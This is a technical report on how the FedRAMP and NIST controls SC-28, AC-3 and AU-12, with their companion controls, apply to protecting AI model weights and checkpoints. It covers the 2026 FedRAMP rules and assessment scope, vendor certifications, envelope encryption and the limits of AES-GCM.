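# Applying the FedRAMP controls SC-28, AC-3 and AU-12 to AI model weights

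## Model weights, FedRAMP and what the three controls say

SC-28, AC-3 and AU-12 come from a catalogue of security requirements that the US government publishes for computer systems. SC-28 covers protecting stored data, AC-3 covers enforcing access permissions, and AU-12 covers generating audit records, the log entries that show who did what. Cloud companies meet all three when they sell to federal agencies through FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services. AI developers, researchers and some government bodies have since borrowed the same controls for the narrower purpose of guarding the files that hold a trained model. FedRAMP appears to have published nothing that applies the three to a provider's own model files, so a developer using them that way has to supply most of the detail.

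### Weights, and what a thief gets

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. To run the model, software combines the user's input with these numbers, layer by layer, to produce an output. The software is fairly short and much of it follows published designs, so the developer's investment is in the weights. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the US research organisation, calls weights "the core intellectual property and operational logic" of the systems that use them. It warns that stolen weights can be used to replicate the model, and that tampering can degrade its performance or enable targeted attacks.

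Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at the end of training and also during it, so that they do not lose the whole run if hardware fails. Development also produces other valuable material, called training artefacts: datasets, training code, records of experiments, and optimizer states. Optimizer states are running statistics that the training algorithm keeps for every weight and needs to resume where it left off.

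A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. (Engineers would call it a trillion-parameter model, but "parameter" has another meaning in the control catalogue.) The file fits on one pocket-sized drive, and a network link of 10 gigabits per second can carry it in about 27 minutes. A checkpoint meant for resuming training is larger. Adam, a common training algorithm, keeps two four-byte statistics per weight, which add another 8 terabytes, but a thief doesn't need them to run the model.

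Anyone who copies the 2-terabyte file gets most of the benefit of the developer's investment without paying for the chips, electricity, data, salaries and failed experiments that went into producing it. The thief still needs code that matches the model's design, and hardware to run it. Just holding the file in memory takes 25 accelerator chips with 80 gigabytes each, which is expensive but far less so than a large training cluster. The thief can also retrain the copy cheaply, for instance to stop it from refusing dangerous requests. The file does not include the staff's know-how or the means to build the next model, which is a reason to protect the training artefacts as well.

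Copying the file differs from imitating the model through its public interface. An imitator opens a customer account, sends many prompts and trains a separate model on the answers. The result is an approximation, and the imitator has to pay for a training run. The stored file never moves, its encryption stays intact, and every request comes from a customer with permission to make it. Logs may well contain the requests, but telling an imitator from a heavy user takes usage analysis and rate limits, which SC-28, AC-3 and AU-12 do not provide. Published guidance can blur the distinction between copying and imitation. RAND lists "model extraction" among the threats that encrypting weights mitigates, but security researchers commonly use that term for imitation by query too, which encrypting the file does not prevent.

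### FedRAMP and the NIST catalogue

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, gives federal agencies a common way to judge whether a cloud service is secure enough to use. A provider implements a baseline, the set of controls for a given level of assurance, and independent assessors test the result. FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance* lists the controls for three levels, now called Class B, Class C and Class D, with D the most demanding. The rules exist to protect government data held by the provider, so it is unclear how far they apply to the provider's own model weights.

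The controls FedRAMP uses were written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, and published in a catalogue called SP 800-53. The current fifth revision, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), sorts the controls into 20 families, such as Access Control (AC) and Audit and Accountability (AU). An update in August 2025 added a few controls on software development and patching but did not change the wording of SC-28, AC-3 or AU-12. NIST describes the catalogue as usable by organizations of any sector and size, on anything from supercomputers to small connected devices, so an AI company with no federal customers can adopt it too.

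### How a control is built

Each control has a short base text that prescribes a capability. Many base texts contain blanks, which NIST calls parameters. An assignment parameter lets the organization write in whatever it likes, while a selection parameter offers a fixed list to choose from. Once someone has filled a blank, the value becomes part of the control, and assessors test the system against the completed sentence. Assessors therefore treat an SC-28 that names customer records as a different requirement from an SC-28 that names model checkpoints.

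Control enhancements follow the base text and are numbered in brackets, as in SC-28(1). An enhancement adds to the base control or strengthens it, and can only be adopted together with it. NIST notes that the numbers don't rank the enhancements, so SC-28(3) is not a stronger version of SC-28(1). Most controls in the catalogue also have a discussion that explains their purpose and gives examples but adds no requirements.

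Two of NIST's rules matter particularly for weights. The first lets an organization use one control several times with different values, so a developer can write one SC-28 for customer data and a stricter one for checkpoints. The second requires an organization that inherits a control from a supplier, as an AI company does when it rents cloud storage, to compare the filled-in values, because two controls with the same number may not give the same protection. FedRAMP can fill in a blank for every provider, but across SC-28, AC-3 and AU-12 it does so only once, in AU-12, and leaves the other blanks to the provider.

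### SC-28: stored data

The base text of SC-28 requires an organization to protect the confidentiality, integrity, or both, of information at rest. It leaves two blanks, one for which of those properties to protect and one for which information to cover. NIST defines information at rest as information that is on a system component, such as a disk or a database, and is neither in process nor in transit. The definition depends on the state of the information, regardless of which device holds it or how often someone uses it.

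The base text of SC-28, often described as the encryption control, does not mention encryption. NIST's discussion lists it as one of several mechanisms, alongside scanning of shared files, write-once storage and keeping data offline. The encryption requirement is in SC-28(1), which calls for cryptographic mechanisms to prevent unauthorized disclosure and modification. SC-28(1) also has blanks where the organization specifies the information to protect and the components or media that hold it. The organization may encrypt whole drives or individual files.

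FedRAMP includes both SC-28 and SC-28(1) in all three classes, which is stricter than NIST's own baselines. CSF Tools' *SC-28*, a page on a website that republishes the NIST catalogue, lists the control in NIST's moderate and high baselines but not the low one. Two other enhancements are relevant to weights, but neither FedRAMP nor NIST includes them in any baseline. SC-28(2) moves chosen information offline, where network intruders can't reach it. SC-28(3) requires protected storage for cryptographic keys, such as a hardware-protected store.

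For the example model, a developer could complete SC-28 and SC-28(1) like this:

- **Properties:** confidentiality and integrity, since a thief wants to read the weights and a saboteur wants to change them.
- **Information:** every checkpoint of the model, including intermediate ones, fine-tuned versions, compressed versions and backups, together with optimizer states, training data and training code.
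- **Components:** the cloud storage that holds the checkpoints, the training cluster's file system, the local drives of the servers that run the model, and backup media.

The word "every" matters in the second item because other versions of the model may be nearly as capable as the released one. These include checkpoints from late in training and a version compressed to one byte per weight, which is a 1-terabyte file that may do almost the same work. If the list names only the final release, an assessor can pass the system while these other versions are stored unencrypted on a research drive. A related RAND recommendation narrows the third item by keeping weights on secure servers and off local devices altogether.

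The definition of "at rest" also limits what SC-28 covers, whatever values are chosen. To answer a user, a server decrypts the weights and loads them into its accelerators' memory. The weights are then in process, and so outside SC-28, for as long as the model runs, which for a popular model is all day. Weights moving between data centres fall under another control, SC-8, which protects information in transit.

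### AC-3: permissions

AC-3 is a single sentence with no blanks for the organization to fill in. It requires the organization to "enforce approved authorizations for logical access to information and system resources", in line with its access control policies. NIST explains that these policies govern what subjects (users or the processes that act for them) may do to objects such as files, records and devices. Logical access means access through the system, so physically removing a drive falls under the physical protection controls instead.

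AC-3 requires the system to enforce access decisions that someone has "approved" elsewhere, but it sets no standard for those decisions. If the policy lets all 2,000 employees of an AI company read the 2-terabyte file, a storage service that admits only those employees complies fully with AC-3. AC-6, least privilege, would push the company to shorten that list because it limits each user to the access their assigned tasks require, but FedRAMP includes AC-6 only from Class C upward.

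With no blank to fill, a developer adapts AC-3 to weights by writing the policy behind it. A strict one for the example model might run:

- The service that answers customers may read the released checkpoint and no other.
- A training job may write new checkpoints and read back its own.
- Researchers may send the model prompts through an internal interface, and may not open the file.
- Copying a checkpoint out of the cluster needs the approval of two named people.

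The last rule, dual authorization, goes beyond base AC-3 and is covered by enhancement AC-3(2). NIST recommends it to guard against insider threats and suggests rotating the approvers to reduce the risk of collusion. Discretionary access control, AC-3(4), lets a person who may read a file pass its contents on. Under mandatory access control, AC-3(3), the system prevents this, but only within its own boundary. NIST describes mandatory access control as most applicable when some users of a system aren't authorized to see all the classified or controlled information on it. An AI company whose staff share one research cluster is in a similar position.

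FedRAMP's baselines include no AC-3 enhancements in any class, so a provider can hold the highest certification without requiring two-person approval for any action, including copying weights. The nearest requirement is SC-7(10), which belongs to another control family and applies only at Class D. It requires the provider to prevent exfiltration of information and to test whether it can do so.

### AU-12: audit records

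AU-12 has three clauses. The first requires the system to be able to generate audit records on the components that the organization names. FedRAMP requires these to include at least all system and network components "where audit capability is deployed/available", which leaves a loophole for components that cannot produce logs. The second clause lets named people choose which types of event each component logs. The third requires the system to generate the records for the event types chosen under AU-2, with the content listed in AU-3.

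For model weights, the first clause of AU-12 should name the storage service, the key service, the training cluster, the servers that run the model, the login system and the network gateways. The second clause, which covers who chooses the events to log, should name security staff, because the record is of little use if researchers with access to the checkpoints can also switch off the logging of checkpoint reads.

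Logging can catch a theft only if it covers the right events, and the catalogue lets organizations leave out important ones. NIST gives the example of an organization that can log every file access but does so only in specific circumstances because of the burden on performance. That is sensible for a system with millions of small files. For weights, however, an investigator would need a record of successful reads by people with permission to read the file. Logging those reads also adds little burden. If the storage splits the example model into 400 pieces of 5 gigabytes, one full load moves 2 terabytes and produces only 400 records. Thousands of servers loading the model at once would produce far more, but that traffic follows a pattern, and a single workstation reading all 400 pieces stands out against it. AU-2 does require the organization to explain why the events it logs are adequate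 to support an investigation afterwards.

AU-3 requires each record to establish the type of event, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people or objects involved. A useful record for the example would show that a named engineer's account, from a given address, successfully read piece 17 of a given checkpoint at 02:14 UTC. The six items do not include the amount of data that moved, which an investigator would use to distinguish reading a file's header from copying the whole file. A developer can add that amount through AU-3(1), which has a blank for additional information and applies from Class C.

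AU-12 covers only the generation of audit records. Separate controls cover reviewing the records (AU-6), protecting them from tampering (AU-9) and keeping them (AU-11). FedRAMP's baselines include two of AU-12's enhancements, both at Class D only. AU-12(1) compiles records from different components into one trail with aligned timestamps, so an investigator can match a decryption in the key service with a read in the storage service. AU-12(3) lets authorized people change, within a set time, what the system logs, for instance when they suspect an intrusion is under way.

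### The companion controls

SC-28, AC-3 and AU-12 are each a single control within a larger family. The System and Communications Protection family, which includes SC-28, has 139 controls and enhancements, according to FedRAMP's *System and Communications Protection (SC)*. People often use SC-28 to mean encryption and keys, AC-3 to mean permissions and multi-factor login, and AU-12 to mean everything about logs, but related controls cover much of this.

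Each control covers a different part of a legitimate read of the example file. An engineer logs in with a password and a hardware security key, and the system verifies her identity (IA-2). The storage service checks that her account may read the checkpoint (AC-3). The file is encrypted on disk (SC-28(1)) with an algorithm that meets the required standard (SC-13), and the key service releases or applies the encryption key according to its own rules (SC-12). Because the security team chose to log reads (AU-2), the system writes a record (AU-12) containing her identity and the file's name (AU-3).

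| Control | What it covers | Companions | What FedRAMP adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC-28 | Protection of stored data; encryption through SC-28(1) | SC-12: key management. SC-13: approved cryptography | Nothing to SC-28 or SC-12; SC-13 must follow FedRAMP's rules on cryptographic modules |
| AC-3 | Enforcement of approved permissions | IA-2: unique identity for each user, with multi-factor login in IA-2(1) and IA-2(2) | Multi-factor login must be phishing-resistant |
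| AU-12 | Generation of audit records | AU-2: which events to log. AU-3: what each record contains | AU-12 applies to at least all components with audit capability |

Of the companion controls, SC-12 leaves the most open. It requires the organization to manage keys according to its own requirements for their generation, distribution, storage, access and destruction, and FedRAMP states that it adds no guidance or values. IA-2 is stricter. Login must be phishing-resistant, meaning that an attacker cannot relay the proof of identity through a fake site. This applies in every class, to both ordinary and administrator accounts. IA-2 also requires the system to tie each user's identity to the processes that act on that user's behalf. Without that link, the log record of a 2-terabyte read might name only a shared service account.

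Inside FedRAMP the shorthand does little harm, because all five companion controls apply in all three classes, so a provider has to meet them too. It causes problems when a contract or a company's security policy outside FedRAMP cites only the three controls. A developer could then encrypt its checkpoints, store the key in the same folder, let staff in with only a password, log nothing but failed logins, and still claim to meet the literal text of SC-28, AC-3 and AU-12.

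## FedRAMP's 2026 rules and whose data they protect

FedRAMP published its Consolidated Rules for 2026 on 24 June 2026, replacing much of its earlier guidance with a single set of numbered rules. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), the earlier guidance was scattered across long narrative documents and FAQs, and providers often had trouble finding the requirements. The new rules use "must" for duties, "should" for recommendations and "may" for options.

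FedRAMP now calls its approvals certifications instead of authorizations, because agencies use "authorization" for their own separate decision to run a system. The former Low, Moderate and High levels are now Classes B, C and D. Class A is a new transitional class for companies that plan to reach a higher one. AI companies still use the old names in their marketing, where "FedRAMP High" means Class D.

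### Two routes, and when the rules bind

A provider can seek certification through Rev5 or 20x. Rev5, named after the fifth revision of the NIST catalogue, requires a provider to document how it meets every control in its baseline. 20x, which FedRAMP launched in 2025, replaces the list of controls with Key Security Indicators, which are outcomes that the provider must show with evidence from the running system. FedRAMP (2026) describes Rev5 as a legacy approach "based primarily on documented plans" and 20x as one based on measured outcomes.

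The rules take effect in stages:

- **4 July 2026:** they bind providers seeking a new 20x certification.
- **1 January 2027:** they bind providers seeking a new Rev5 certification and providers that already hold either type. For most rules, existing holders have until their first independent assessment begun after this date.
- **1 June 2027:** the grace period on encryption software ends for existing Rev5 holders.
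- **11 June 2027:** FedRAMP stops accepting new Rev5 certifications.
- **31 December 2028:** the 2026 rules expire, according to FedRAMP.

From mid-2027, an AI developer seeking its first certificate will have to use 20x. Contracts and security policies that cite SC-28, AC-3 and AU-12 by number will refer to controls that new applicants no longer document individually.

Class A has no control list. FedRAMP (2026) admits a company to this class if it has passed another recognised security review in the past 12 months, such as SOC 2 Type II, a common private-sector audit. The company must then address a short set of FedRAMP rules and seven indicators. One of the seven covers logging modifications to the service, but this does not include copying a checkpoint, because copying does not modify the service. The seven do not include the indicator on which events to log, although the earlier audit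 may have covered that subject.

### Where the controls stand under Rev5

SC-28, SC-28(1), AC-3 and AU-12 are in Classes B, C and D, as are their companion controls for keys, cryptography, login and log content. For SC-28 and SC-28(1), FedRAMP's earlier Rev5 baseline specified both confidentiality and integrity and named the components on which providers had to encrypt data. FedRAMP now gives no guidance or values for either, so providers must choose the values themselves and document their choices in the Security Decision Record.

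Dropping the two properties makes little difference, because SC-28(1) already requires cryptography to protect against both disclosure and modification. Dropping the components matters more for weights, because a developer could now complete the control by naming only the databases that hold customers' conversations and leaving out the storage that holds its checkpoints.

AC-3 and AU-12 are also on FedRAMP's list of controls that assessors must test every year, in all three classes. AU-2 and AU-3, which determine which events are logged and what the records contain, are on the list too. AU-9, which protects logs from tampering, is in the same baselines but not on the annual list.

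The table shows which classes require the base controls and the stronger options most relevant to weights.

| Control or enhancement | What it requires | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| SC-28, SC-28(1), AC-3, AU-12 | The base requirements, with encryption at rest | B, C, D |
| SC-12, SC-13, IA-2, AU-2, AU-3 | Keys, cryptography, login, choice of events, log content | B, C, D |
| AC-6 | Least privilege | C, D |
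| AC-2(12) | Monitoring of accounts for unusual use | C, D |
| SI-4(18) | Analysis of outgoing traffic for covert exfiltration | C, D |
| SC-7(10) | Prevention of exfiltration, with tests | D |
| AU-9(2) | Storage of logs on a physically separate system | D |
| AU-10 | Irrefutable evidence of who performed an action | D |
| AU-12(1), AU-12(3) | One time-aligned audit trail; quick changes to logging | D |
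| AC-3(2) | Approval by two people | None |
| AC-3(11) | Restricted access to stores of named types of information | None |
| SC-12(6) | Physical control of keys when an outside provider encrypts the data | None |
| SC-28(2), SC-28(3) | Offline storage; protected storage for keys | None |

Several of the options that would help most against theft of a single very valuable file are not required by any class. For example, FedRAMP's *Access Control (AC)* lists AC-3(11) without a class, but a developer could use it to restrict access to the stores that hold its checkpoints. SC-12(6) would help a developer that rents storage, because it would keep the keys out of the storage company's physical possession.

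Class D comes closest to defending against theft. For AU-10, FedRAMP requires the evidence to cover at least adding, modifying, deleting, approving, sending and receiving data. An engineer who sent the example 2-terabyte checkpoint to an outside address would therefore leave proof, provided the system recognised the transfer. FedRAMP's list does not include reading the file, though a provider can add it.

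### The same controls under 20x

FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists related NIST controls beside most indicators, and FedRAMP revised many of these mappings on 13 October 2026. The mappings are cross-references, so a 20x provider has to show the outcome in the indicator but does not write a separate account of how it meets each mapped control.

AC-3 maps to three indicators. Under KSI-IAM-APM, the provider uses passwordless login where feasible, and otherwise strong passwords with phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication. KSI-IAM-ELP limits each user or device to the resources it needs. KSI-IAM-JIT covers role-based permissions granted "just in time". For example, an engineer fixing a fault might receive permission to read a checkpoint for one hour.

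KSI-IAM-ELP and KSI-IAM-JIT are stricter than AC-3, which only requires the system to enforce whatever access the policy allows. A company that lets all 2,000 employees read the model file would struggle to show that they all need it.

AU-12 maps to KSI-MLA-LET, under which the provider maintains a list of the resources and event types it logs and keeps checking that they are logged. The provider writes this list, as under Rev5, so it might leave out reads of checkpoints. AU-12(1), which Rev5 requires only in Class D, maps to KSI-MLA-OSM, an indicator for centralised, tamper-resistant logging.

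SC-12 maps to KSI-SVC-ASM, under which the provider automates the management, protection and regular rotation of digital keys and other secrets. FedRAMP maps SC-28(1) to a separate set of rules on cryptographic modules, the hardware or software components that carry out encryption. These rules replaced an earlier FedRAMP indicator on the subject and also apply to Rev5 providers.

FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) sets rules for using cryptographic modules validated under NIST's programme, in which independent laboratories test the modules. Class A and B providers MAY use validated modules, Class C providers SHOULD and Class D providers MUST. Providers in every class can also use newer versions of a validated module (an "update stream"), but FedRAMP clarified in October 2026 that this does not cover new algorithms added in an update. Providers in Classes B, C and D must also document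 which modules they use and whether these are validated.

All these duties apply only where cryptography protects "federal customer data". A Class D provider must therefore use a validated module to encrypt an agency's uploaded documents. The module rules would not require one for the example checkpoint unless the file contained the agency's data.

The practical strength of 20x is its testing. A Class B provider should have at least one automated check for each indicator, while a Class C provider must have two and a Class D provider four. For least privilege on a checkpoint store, one check could list every account able to read the files and compare it with the approved list. Another could try to read a file from an ordinary researcher's account and confirm that the attempt fails. Class C providers must also supply at least six months of results, and Class D providers 18 months. A new service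 only needs to have the measurements in place and commit to supplying them. These measurements would reveal a permission that someone widened and forgot, which a yearly review of documents might miss.

### Whose data the rules protect

These rules apply to a developer's weights only if the weights fall within the scope of a FedRAMP assessment. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires a provider to include every information resource that is likely to handle federal customer data, or likely to affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. An information resource can be almost anything in the provider's business, including hardware, software, code, staff and written procedures. "Handle" covers any action taken with information.

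FedRAMP defines federal customer data as the information, content and materials that an agency or its authorized users supply to the service for processing or storage. The definition excludes account information, telemetry and similar metadata that the provider generates. A model that a company trained before the agency became a customer is not federal customer data. Its weights can still be in scope as a resource that handles such data, and how much protection that gives them depends on how the developer uses them.

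In the first case, the example model answers an agency's questions, and its weights are in scope because the server combines them with the agency's text to produce each answer. Someone who altered the weights could make the model drop a clause while editing an agency's contract, which would damage the integrity of the agency's data. If the provider keeps the weights in rented storage, it must also document how it uses and configures that service, why it needs the service, and what it does to reduce the risk.

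Once the weights are in scope, AC-3 applies to them, as it does to everything inside the boundary. But SC-28 covers the model file only if the provider names it, and AU-12 records each read only if the provider chose to log reads.

FedRAMP's incident rules have a similar gap. A provider has to report an incident only if it affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. If an intruder used a stolen login to copy the 2-terabyte file and touched nothing else, the theft could cost the developer a large part of its investment without being reportable to FedRAMP, because no agency data leaked or changed.

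In practice, the same login might also have given access to the agency's conversations, and the provider would then probably have to report the incident. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the deadline for a first report ranges from 15 minutes for the more severe incidents in Class D to one business day for the mildest in Classes A and B. Severity depends on the effect on customers, not on the developer's own loss, and the provider should assume the worst rating while the effect on customers is unknown.

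The position changes if the provider fine-tunes the model on an agency's data, such as 50,000 uploaded case files. The files are clearly federal customer data. The resulting weights fit that definition less well, since the provider produced them from the agency's material, but they are also not among the kinds of metadata that FedRAMP excludes. Language models can memorise and reproduce passages from their training data, so a thief might recover parts of the case files from the weights. That risk is enough to bring the fine-tuned weights into scope and to make their theft likely to be reportable.

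A cautious provider would treat such weights as federal customer data. This can take less work than it sounds, because fine-tuning often produces a small separate file of changes, called an adapter, that the server applies on top of the original model. The original weights don't change, so the risk to the case files lies in the adapter. An optional 20x indicator covers prompt removal of unwanted agency data on request, including from backups where appropriate. This is harder for weights than for stored files, because removing a case file's influence may mean repeating the fine-tuning without it. FedRAMP notes that a contract can require a provider to protect more than the definition covers, so an agency could require this protection by naming fine-tuned weights in the agreement.

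An unreleased model in a research cluster is usually out of scope, even if it is the company's most capable and valuable model. If the cluster has no agency users and no route to agency data, it neither handles that data nor affects it. Schellman, a security assessment firm, also reads the 2026 rules to mean that a provider can leave out a service that doesn't touch federal data and couldn't affect it. FedRAMP lets a provider add material about other systems to its certification package, but the provider must mark it as separate, and those systems do not become certified.

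Shared systems make the scope harder to decide. If researchers and the government service use the same login system, it is in scope, because an intruder who controlled it could reach agency data. The research cluster's storage may still be outside. The case for including the cluster is stronger if the company trains its next government model there, since tampering with a checkpoint could affect agency data after release. FedRAMP defines "likely" only as "a reasonable degree of probability based on context", so a provider and its assessor could disagree. Even then, the reason for including the cluster would be the danger of tampering, because copying the unreleased model would not harm an agency's data.

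### The certificates AI developers hold

OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April 2026 that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API Platform had achieved 20x Moderate, now Class C. A FedRAMP marketplace entry that appears to be for the same offering dates the certification to 9 January 2026 and lists its type as "20x Pilot". The certificate covers separate government versions of these products. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* tells API customers to send every request through a designated endpoint, and its *Product compliance status* lists ChatGPT FedRAMP as a separate product.

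Anthropic says that Claude for Government is authorized at FedRAMP High but that Claude Enterprise, its ordinary business product, is not authorized. According to Anthropic's *Claude for government*, the government product connects to a dedicated environment inside the certified boundary of Palantir, a data-analytics company. Agencies can also use Claude through Amazon's and Google's government services. Washington Technology's *AWS GovCloud gets high-level security approvals for Anthropic and Meta AI models* (2025) reported that Amazon's government cloud had gained approval at High to host Claude and Meta's Llama models. FedRAMP's marketplace entry *Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform* lists a 20x certification at Class B for the AI search company Perplexity.

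| Product | Level | Certified environment |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform, government versions | Class C (Moderate), 20x | OpenAI's |
| Claude for Government | High | Palantir's |
| Claude in Amazon Bedrock | High | Amazon's GovCloud |
| Claude on Google Cloud Vertex AI | High | Google's, with Assured Workloads |
| Llama in Amazon's government cloud | High | Amazon's GovCloud |
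| Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform | Class B (Low), 20x | Perplexity's |

### Whether a certificate is evidence that weights are safe

A certificate arguably counts in a developer's favour. When a model runs in a certified environment, that environment holds a working copy of its weights. Staff who log in must use phishing-resistant authentication, and an independent assessor returns each year. Rev5 providers carry out penetration tests in Classes B, C and D, red-team exercises (simulated attacks) in Classes C and D, and exfiltration tests in Class D. These measures hinder the theft of any file, including weights. A company that has built them for one environment also has the staff and tools to repeat them elsewhere, although FedRAMP doesn't require it to.

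Amazon hosts Meta's Llama at FedRAMP High, even though Meta lets the public download the model's weights. This is acceptable because the certificate concerns the data that agencies send to the model. Hosting a model in a FedRAMP High environment is therefore not evidence that its weights are secret.

For a closed model such as Claude, the certificate is some evidence about the copy in the certified environment. The developer's original checkpoints, its research models and the copies behind its commercial products may all be elsewhere. Anthropic describes its models as software components, which FedRAMP does not certify, and tells customers to rely on the hosting platform's certification. An assessor who examines Amazon's or Palantir's environment does not need to visit Anthropic's training cluster. The same caution applies to US export rules that have used FedRAMP High as a security benchmark.

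An agency with access to a Rev5 certification package can look for more direct evidence in the Security Decision Record. The record should show whether the provider named model checkpoints under SC-28 and chose to log successful reads of them under AU-2. If it has neither entry, the provider may have passed its assessment with unencrypted checkpoints and no log of who reads them.

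## A stored checkpoint in a cloud: encryption and key management under SC-28

Suppose a developer does name its checkpoints under SC-28(1), and keeps the 2-terabyte example model in S3, Amazon Web Services' (AWS) file storage service. Encrypting the model takes almost no work, because AWS has automatically encrypted every new upload to S3 since January 2023, at no extra charge. The harder decisions are about the keys, and SC-12 leaves the requirements for managing those to the developer.

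The training cluster writes the checkpoint as 400 files of 5 gigabytes each and sends them to S3 over an encrypted connection. They stay there until a server that handles customer requests fetches them and loads the weights into its accelerators. SC-28 applies while the files are in storage, and SC-8 applies to the two transfers.

### Envelope encryption

Cloud storage services generally encrypt files with the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. A 256-bit AES key is 32 bytes long, so encrypting a 2-terabyte checkpoint reduces the problem to protecting 32 bytes. A good place to keep the key is a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without releasing them. AWS's key service can't encrypt a whole model directly because it accepts at most 4 kilobytes per encryption request.

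Envelope encryption solves this with two layers of keys. A data key encrypts the file, and a key-encryption key in the HSM encrypts the data key, which engineers call wrapping it. When the training cluster uploads one of the 400 files, the process AWS describes runs as follows:

1. S3 asks the Key Management Service (KMS) for a data key and specifies which key-encryption key to use.
2. KMS generates the data key, wraps it, and returns both the plain and the wrapped version.
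3. S3 encrypts the file with the plain data key, then removes that key from memory as soon as possible.
4. S3 stores the wrapped data key with the encrypted file.

To load the model, a server requests the file from S3. S3 sends the wrapped data key to KMS, which unwraps and returns it. S3 then decrypts the file, discards the unwrapped key and sends the decrypted file to the server over an encrypted connection.

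Storing the wrapped key beside the file is safe because nobody can unwrap it without the key-encryption key. According to AWS, that key exists in plain form only inside the HSMs, and only while in use. This provides the hardware-protected key store described in SC-28(3), which no FedRAMP class requires.

AWS's *Reducing the cost of SSE-KMS with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys* explains that, by default, S3 uses a separate data key for each file and calls KMS on every request. Loading the example model once therefore takes 400 calls, and 1,000 servers restarting together make 400,000. With the optional bucket keys feature, S3 holds an intermediate key for a limited time and uses it to protect the data keys, which can cut the cost of these calls by up to 99 percent.

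A drawback of this saving is that the KMS logs no longer show which checkpoint someone opened, because with bucket keys the "encryption context" sent with each KMS call identifies only the bucket that holds the files. Without bucket keys, the context is the file's full name, and decryption fails if that name differs from the one used at encryption, so a wrapped key moved to another file is useless.

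Google Cloud (2024) uses more layers of keys. It splits stored data into chunks of up to several gigabytes, each with its own data key, so a leaked data key exposes only one chunk. An internal service called Keystore holds the key-encryption keys and does not export them. A master key wraps the keys in Keystore, and a root key wraps the master key. Google keeps the root key in the memory of a few dedicated machines and backs it up on secure hardware in safes that only a few employees can open. Each layer has fewer keys than the one below, which makes it practical to protect the top layers heavily.

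### Fitting 2 terabytes into AES-GCM

AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time, and a "mode of operation" extends it to longer data. AWS KMS uses Galois/Counter Mode (GCM) to wrap keys, and Google prefers it for stored data. A developer that encrypts checkpoints before uploading them will probably use GCM too, and its own software must then stay within GCM's limits.

GCM takes a key and a nonce, a number that must never repeat under the same key. It attaches a counter to the nonce, encrypts each counter value with AES, and combines each result with 16 bytes of the file. It also computes an authentication tag, a checksum that requires the key. If someone has altered the encrypted file, the tag no longer matches and decryption returns an error instead of data. GCM can thus protect against both disclosure and modification, as SC-28(1) requires.

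The counter is 32 bits long, so it can number about 4.3 billion blocks of 16 bytes. Dworkin (2007), in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, the NIST standard for GCM, accordingly limits one operation to 2^39 − 256 bits:

(2^39 − 256) ÷ 8 = 68,719,476,704 bytes, or just under 64 GiB

A GiB, or gibibyte, is 2^30 bytes. The 2-terabyte checkpoint is about 29 times too long for one operation, so the developer has to split it into at least 30 pieces. Smaller pieces are more practical, because a server can decrypt many of them in parallel and fetch a damaged one again quickly. With pieces of 64 MiB, or 67,108,864 bytes:

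2,000,000,000,000 ÷ 67,108,864 ≈ 29,802.3, which rounds up to 29,803 pieces

Each piece needs its own nonce, commonly 96 random bits. Because random nonces can collide, Dworkin limits this method to 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) encryptions per key. The example uses 29,803, and the probability that any two of its nonces match is about 6 in 10^21. The nonces and 128-bit tags add 28 bytes per piece, less than a megabyte in total.

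A software bug is a more realistic danger than an unlucky draw. For example, a program that numbers its nonces from zero might crash, restart and begin again at zero with the same key. An attacker who obtained two pieces encrypted with the same key and nonce could cancel out the encryption and learn how their contents differ. Dworkin warns that the attacker could probably also recover the internal value used to compute the tags, and use it to forge data that passes the check. The attacker could then change the weights without triggering an error.

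A longer tag also makes forgery less likely to succeed. Dworkin describes an attack that succeeds with a probability of about n/2^t, where n is the number of 16-byte blocks and t is the tag length in bits. A 64 MiB piece has about 2^22 blocks, so the probability is about 2^−106 with a 128-bit tag and about 1 in 1,000 with a 32-bit tag, which the standard allows only under restrictions.

A valid tag doesn't prove that a piece is in the right place. Someone with write access to the storage could swap two pieces, or insert one from an older checkpoint encrypted under the same key, and every tag would still match. GCM can authenticate extra data without encrypting it, so the developer should include the checkpoint's name, the piece's number and the total number of pieces in that data.

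Tags also can't show which holder of a data key wrote a piece, because anyone who can decrypt the piece can create a valid replacement. RAND's *Security Controls Related to Model Weights* recommends checking weights with hashes, checksums and digital signatures. A signature helps most against an insider. If only the release process holds the signing key, a server can reject a checkpoint that anyone else has changed. Signatures also help when S3 does the encrypting, because S3 encrypts tampered uploads as well as genuine ones.

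NIST is revising its 2007 GCM standard. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) reports that workshop participants considered the limit of 2^32 random nonces a significant problem because heavy users have to change keys often. NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposes a wider variant of GCM, possibly with 2^64 operations per key, and says the revision will remove tags shorter than 96 bits. NIST had no draft text as of June 2026, so the 2007 limits still apply.

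These changes would make little difference to a checkpoint with 29,803 pieces and 128-bit tags. The limit on nonces matters more for a key service that wraps billions of data keys. AWS avoids the limit by using the KMS key and a 128-bit random number to derive a new encryption key for every call.

### Who can still read the file

The drive or the storage service can encrypt the checkpoint, or the developer can encrypt it on its own machines before upload, which is known as client-side encryption. Any of the three could meet SC-28(1), but they prevent different people from reading the weights.

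| Where encryption happens | Thief with a stolen drive | Cloud administrator who copies stored data | Stolen employee account with full read permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive only | Cannot read it | Can read it | Can read it |
| Storage service, provider's keys | Cannot read it | Needs access to the provider's keys | Can read it |
| Storage service, developer's key in KMS | Cannot read it | Needs permission to use that key | Can read it |
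| Client-side | Cannot read it | Cannot read it without the developer's key | Can read it if the account can also use the key |

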